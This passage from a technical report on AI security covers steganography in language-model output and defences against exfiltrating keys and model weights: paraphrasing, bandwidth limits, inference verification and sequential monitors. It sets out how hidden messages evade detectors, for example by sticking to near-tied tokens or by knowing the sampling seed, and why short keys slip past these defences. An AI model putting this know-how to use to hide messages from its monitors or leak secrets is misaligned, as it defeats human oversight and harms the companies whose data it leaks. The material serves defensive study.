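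Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues also mention, could reduce that conflict. They can let someone prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are. The provider could then link a person's requests without knowing their name, although the requests themselves may reveal it. Attackers could also buy or borrow other people's credentials, so the protection would depend on how much that costs.

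## Messages hidden in ordinary model text, and limits on how much can leave

Even a monitor with an account's complete history can miss a message hidden by steganography, because the text reads as an ordinary answer and the secret is encoded in word choices, such as "big" or "large". If the sender hides it well enough, no monitor that reads only the text can detect the message. The defender can still destroy the message by rewriting the text, or limit how much text leaves.

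### When a hidden message is undetectable

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined the security of hidden messages by comparing two probability distributions. *P*_C describes normal text, and *P*_S describes text with a hidden message. The distance between them is the relative entropy, or divergence:

D(*P*_C‖*P*_S) = Σ *P*_C(*x*) log₂ (*P*_C(*x*) / *P*_S(*x*))

The sum runs over all possible texts *x*. If the divergence is zero, each text has the same probability whether or not a message is hidden, so no detector can do better than chance. For example, a detector that flags 1% of normal texts will also flag 1% of texts with hidden messages.

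Suppose a writer normally chooses "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20%. A sender hides a random key by using one word for 0 and the other for 1. The key has about as many zeros as ones, so the sender chooses each word about half the time. The divergence between the normal and altered word choices is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits per choice. If each text contains ten such choices, a detector that flags texts using "big" four or fewer times catches 38% of the hidden messages and wrongly flags 0.6% of normal texts. With 100 choices, a detector that flags texts using "big" 65 or fewer times catches 99.9% and wrongly flags fewer than one normal text in 1,000. A message with a small divergence per choice can therefore escape detection if it is short, but becomes easier to detect as it gets longer.

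A more careful sender could keep the usual 80:20 mix. The divergence would be zero, but each choice would carry at most 0.72 bits instead of one. Language models make this practical because they calculate a probability for every possible next token, and someone who controls the model can use those probabilities to keep the text looking normal.

Cryptographers proved in 2002 that, for any efficient detector, there is a way to hide messages in text so that the detector flags it barely more often than honest text (explained in Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). The proof needs only standard cryptographic assumptions, although the hiding method may take too much computation to be practical. The theorem also covers only detectors that use nothing but the distribution of normal text. A monitor that has access to the random numbers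 the model used to pick its words can do better.

### How well current models hide messages

An attacker who controls the server can choose tokens with mathematical precision. An agent that someone has misled has to hide the message by following instructions, which is harder. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, tested this on three models. They gave each model an ordinary request, a private message and one of six rules for hiding it. The same model then received the finished text, the request and the rule, and tried to recover the message. Each model wrote 400 texts per rule, 7,200 in total. Their counts give these recovery rates for two of the rules:

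| Model | Easier rule | Harder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61% | 9% |

GPT-5.4-mini did badly on the harder rule mostly because 337 of its 400 texts were too short to hold the message.

These rates probably overstate how well the models could leak an access key. The scoring compared only letters and ignored capitalization, but a key with one wrong digit or capital is useless. Gemini also seems to have guessed some messages. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the changed one in four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was evidently reading the hidden message, but it may have corrected what looked like a typing error, which would be impossible with a random key. However,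 all three are their makers' smaller models, and larger ones would probably do better.

A text can contain a hidden message even if a model fails to recover it. An ordinary program reconstructed the message in 168 texts where the model had failed. In 706 texts, the program found the message in patterns that the rule hadn't specified, and Gemini had written 675 of these. This is unlikely to be coincidence, because the same checks found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages. A monitor that knew the rule could therefore still check the wrong patterns.

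Models also differ widely in their ability to recover hidden messages. Given the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. In a separate test on 72 texts, detailed instructions on how to extract the message raised Claude's score from 5 to 57. A guard model, which would not have such instructions, might therefore miss a message it is capable of extracting.

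### Rewriting the reply

If a second model paraphrases each reply, the receiver sees the paraphraser's choice between "big" and "large" instead of the sender's. The defender can do this without knowing whether the reply contained a message.

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested whether rewriting model replies prevents the recovery of hidden messages. They used replies from two open models with 7 billion parameters each, and hid messages in 104 of the replies through the choice of synonyms. Rewriting every reply prevented full recovery of 103 messages. Rewriting only the replies that a detector flagged, with the detector set to flag about 1% of normal replies, prevented the recovery of just one.

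The rewriting was equally good in both tests, but the detector rarely triggered it. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 clean replies. Dimgba and Williams also simulated an attacker who could switch to another hiding method after a failure. Switching let the attacker recover more bits, but the gains were not statistically significant. Randomizing the rewriting gave no lasting advantage.

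Preventing full recovery is also not quite enough, because an attacker who receives 120 bits of a 128-bit key and knows which eight are missing has only 256 possible keys left to try. Some patterns survive rewriting too. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company puts into its model's text to recognise it later, and Dimgba and Williams cite evidence that watermarks can remain detectable after paraphrasing if the text is long enough. But a watermark only has to convey a yes or no, so a secret of many bits would need far more text to survive in the same way.

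#### What rewriting leaves in and what it breaks

A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it also keeps any message hidden in the meaning. If an agent recommends one of eight equally suitable hotels, the choice can carry three bits, and the paraphraser can't change the hotel. The order of five equally good suggestions can carry almost seven bits. The paraphraser could shuffle them, but only if the order is known not to matter to the user.

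Rewriting is risky for code and exact data. If the paraphraser renames a function in one file, other files that call it stop working. Account numbers, web addresses, commands and quotations must stay exactly as they are. Even in prose, changing "at most 5 mg" to "about 5 mg" can be dangerous. Dimgba and Williams caution that a high semantic similarity score doesn't show that the paraphrase kept every fact and instruction.

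For structured output, an ordinary program is safer than a paraphraser. It can rewrite a data file with standard spacing and a fixed order of fields, and a code formatter can similarly standardise a program's layout. Like the traffic normaliser in the section on data loss prevention, this removes choices that could carry a hidden message without changing what the file does. A filter can also delete invisible formatting characters, which Dimgba and Williams used as a simple comparison case. But a formatter doesn't change names and comments in the code, which leave plenty of room for a hidden message.

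Paraphrasing also takes time and money. A second model has to rewrite every reply, which roughly doubles the number of tokens generated. It needs at least a complete sentence before it can start, so a streamed reply reaches the user later.

### How long a leak takes

If the defender can't reliably find or destroy hidden messages, it matters how fast they can leave:

leak time = size of the secret in bits / hidden bits per day

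The hidden bits per day are the number of tokens the attacker receives each day, multiplied by the hidden bits per token. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes of eight bits each, or 8 trillion bits. At one hidden bit per token, a terabyte therefore takes 8 trillion tokens. For an attacker who receives a million tokens a day, the formula gives:

| Secret | Tokens at one bit per token | Leak time |
|---|---|---|
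| 256-bit key | 256 | 22 seconds |
| Customer list of 100 kilobytes | 800,000 | 19 hours |
| Model weights of one terabyte | 8 trillion | 22,000 years |

A limit on output volume can protect a terabyte of data but not a 256-bit key. Even if the defender limited the attacker to 1,000 tokens a day, the attacker could send out three keys in that time. Measuring outbound information, as described in the section on data loss prevention, has the same weakness, because 256 bits are too few to stand out in normal traffic.

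How long a leak takes matters only relative to how long the secret stays valuable. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a stolen model may be worthless if the theft takes years, because better models will have replaced it. A company can also replace a leaked key, but a model that writes 50 tokens per second produces 256 tokens in about five seconds, and no company changes its keys that often.

### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

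A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on other computers, without the classifiers and account bans that its maker relies on. Because the weights are very large, limits on the volume of outgoing data are well suited to protecting them.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced limits on the bandwidth of data leaving the secure systems that hold its model weights. Copying the weights out quickly would cause unusually heavy traffic, which the security systems can detect and block, while copying them slowly would give Anthropic more time to discover the attacker. The company expects the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected is very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken into its systems.

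Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists these bandwidth limits among more than 100 new security controls and calls the limits preliminary and experimental. Most of the other controls follow established practice, such as requiring a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. Setting the limits had the side benefit of making Anthropic find out how data flowed out of its systems. Anthropic regards the limits as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, which it may eventually do. The protections target criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, and don't cover the most capable state hackers. Anthropic didn't publish the bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long leaking the weights would take.

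#### An estimate with realistic traffic

A bandwidth limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need, and an attacker inside the server can hide data in their replies. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long that would take. In their scenario, the attacker controls the server and also has many fake customer accounts that receive the replies. The leak time in days is

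*T* = *M*·*c* / (*E*·*N*·*s*)

*M* is the size of the weights in bits, and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression. *E* is the number of bits sent to each account per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The numerator is the size of the secret, and the denominator is the number of hidden bits sent per day.

For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, *M* is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. Brown and colleagues allow for up to 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, with a tenth of the output available for hidden data. That gives 4.8 billion hidden bits per day, so the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days. They also assume a 0.1% chance per day that the defender discovers the theft, which makes the attacker's chance of finishing 0.999 to the power of *T*:

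| Output per account and day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| Ten pages and one image | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, more than 99% |

The defender can't rely on the full size of the weights, because a thief can compress them before sending them out. A thief can also compress them more than a company would, since the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently and can be repaired later to work well. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss of accuracy, and they think larger models may allow 100-fold compression or more. The 32-fold figure for a very large model is an assumption.

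Images shorten the leak time even more than compression does, because one image contains as much data as 500 pages of text. A company can generate images on separate servers, so that the server with the language model's weights sends out only text.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Brown and colleagues assume it stays at 0.1% per day however much the attacker sends, but acknowledge that more activity might raise it. At 1% per day, the chance of finishing the 188-day theft would fall from 83% to 15%.

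#### Smaller replies, tighter limits

A company could lower the bandwidth limit if its replies took up less space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studied how far model text can be compressed. Ordinary compression reduces text to about a third of its size. Using a language model's predictions to give likely tokens shorter codes reduces some text to about a tenth. Having the model write a shorter version first reduced replies to about 3% of their original size, but that changes the wording, which carries the same risks for code and exact data as paraphrasing.

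The paper's most extreme method sends ten bits per reply. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the secure system, drafts an answer and prepares ten yes-or-no questions about it. Claude Opus, the large model inside, sends only the ten answers, and Haiku uses them to revise its draft. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, this corrected between 7% and 72% of Haiku's answers, depending on the benchmark.

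Haiku achieved much of that gain without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it rescued 19% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23% with Opus's help. On a harder mathematics competition, it did slightly better without Opus. Customers would therefore lose much of what they pay for in a large model. At ten bits per reply, sending a terabyte would take 800 billion replies, but a 256-bit key would take only 26.

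### Checking how the server chose its words

A company can try to reduce how many bits an attacker controls instead of sending fewer bits. Rinberg and colleagues propose inference verification, in which a trusted server recomputes replies to check whether the main server tampered with the choice of any token.

A verifier can detect messages hidden in a model's word choices because the model's random choices are reproducible. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A starting value called the seed determines all the random numbers. Suppose "big" scores 2.0 and "large" scores 1.8, and the seed gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so an honest server has to write "large". If a server writes "big" to send a 0, a verifier who knows the seed can detect it, although both words look natural to a reader. The theorem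 about undetectable messages doesn't apply to this verifier because the verifier knows the seed.

The check has three steps:

1. A separate server logs each prompt, the reply and the seed.
2. The verification server runs the same model on a random sample of the logs and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
3. The security team investigates replies with too many differences.

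Verifying a reply takes less hardware time than writing it because the complete text already exists, so the model can process all positions at once instead of one token after another. This uses the hardware several times more efficiently.

#### Honest differences

Even an uncompromised server doesn't reproduce every token exactly. Computers round numbers, and a busy server may add them in a different order, which slightly changes the model's scores for possible next tokens. If "big" and "large" are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. In the researchers' experiments, more than one token was possible at only about 2% of positions, but an attacker can hide data in the choice of token at those positions.

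The verifier therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token, given the seed and some rounding noise. It accepts likely tokens. An unlikely token counts as suspicious if the model ranked it among its top eight candidates before the random numbers were applied, and as dangerous otherwise.

This classification limits how much an attacker can send. If the verifier would accept any of *n* tokens at a position, the choice carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a position with one acceptable token carries nothing. A suspicious token carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whereas a free choice from the whole vocabulary would carry about 16.

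Rinberg and colleagues tested the verifier on replies to 500 real chat prompts, using four open models. On the largest, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the original capacity without sending dangerous tokens. At that rate, an attacker hiding a terabyte of weights in a terabyte of daily traffic would need more than 200 days to send them, instead of about one.

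The 200-fold figure assumes that without verification the attacker could fill every reply with stolen data, which even a simple filter for unnatural text should detect. Verification limits the attacker to 0.5% of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits, per token. That is about twelve times slower than hiding one bit per token in ordinary text, and a real attacker would probably achieve less than the limit.

The false positive rate is unclear because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), while the main text gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). If errors were independent across tokens, 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one wrongly flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, and more than 99% would at a rate of 1%.

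#### What the verifier has to trust

The scheme needs an uncompromised verification server and complete logs that nobody can alter. The attacker must not be able to predict which replies the verifier will check or choose the seeds. An attacker who could choose seeds could try many until a correctly generated reply happened to contain the message, and that reply would pass verification. The scheme also does not cover other channels, such as the timing of replies.

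Random checks work well against bulk theft. If 1% of all replies carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But a key may fit into a single reply, and a company that checks 1% of its traffic will miss that reply 99% of the time. To stop that leak, the company would have to verify every reply before sending it. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option, in which the server generates a new reply whenever one fails the check.

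The scheme detects tampering with the server, so it also misses leaks caused by prompt injection. If planted instructions make the agent hide a password in its answer, the model assigns high probability to the words that carry the password. A server that hasn't been tampered with then samples those words normally, and the reply passes verification.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can limit the deviations to a few places per reply where the top token choices are nearly tied, so that each deviation looks like rounding noise. Raising the alarm at the first dangerous token fails in practice because, even at a false positive rate of 0.01% per token, 250 honest replies of 280 tokens would produce about seven false flags.

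Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine evidence from many replies instead. For each reply, their monitor records whether any token differed from the recomputed one by a wide margin, which rounding rarely causes. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose at most 10% of honest replies contain such a difference. At the strongest setting, a reply with a difference multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. For honest traffic, the average factor is

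0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. Four replies in a row with a difference would raise it to about 915. The alarm goes off at 200. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor averages seven such scores with different margins. Allowing for errors in estimating the honest rate, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee lasts only as long as the honest traffic stays similar, so a company would have to recalibrate after changing its model or server software.

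The researchers tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each of four models. It never raised a false alarm on honest traffic. An attacker who didn't know the seed was caught in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knew the seed could stick to the closest ties and was much harder to catch:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams with an alarm |
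|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE, 7B | 0.046 | 2% |

The last two models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. Even without an attack, both produced more differences, and wider ones, than the other two models, so hidden messages were harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

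At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens to leak, but a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400. That is roughly 30 replies of the length in the test, where the monitor raised no alarm in 250 replies. Even the attacker without the seed could have stolen a key from the 32B model. The alarm typically came after nine replies, which would already have carried about 700 bits if they were as long as the honest ones. Slowing the leak further doesn't solve this, because a key is so short. Keeping the key off the server is safer, as in the designs from the section on secret scanning.
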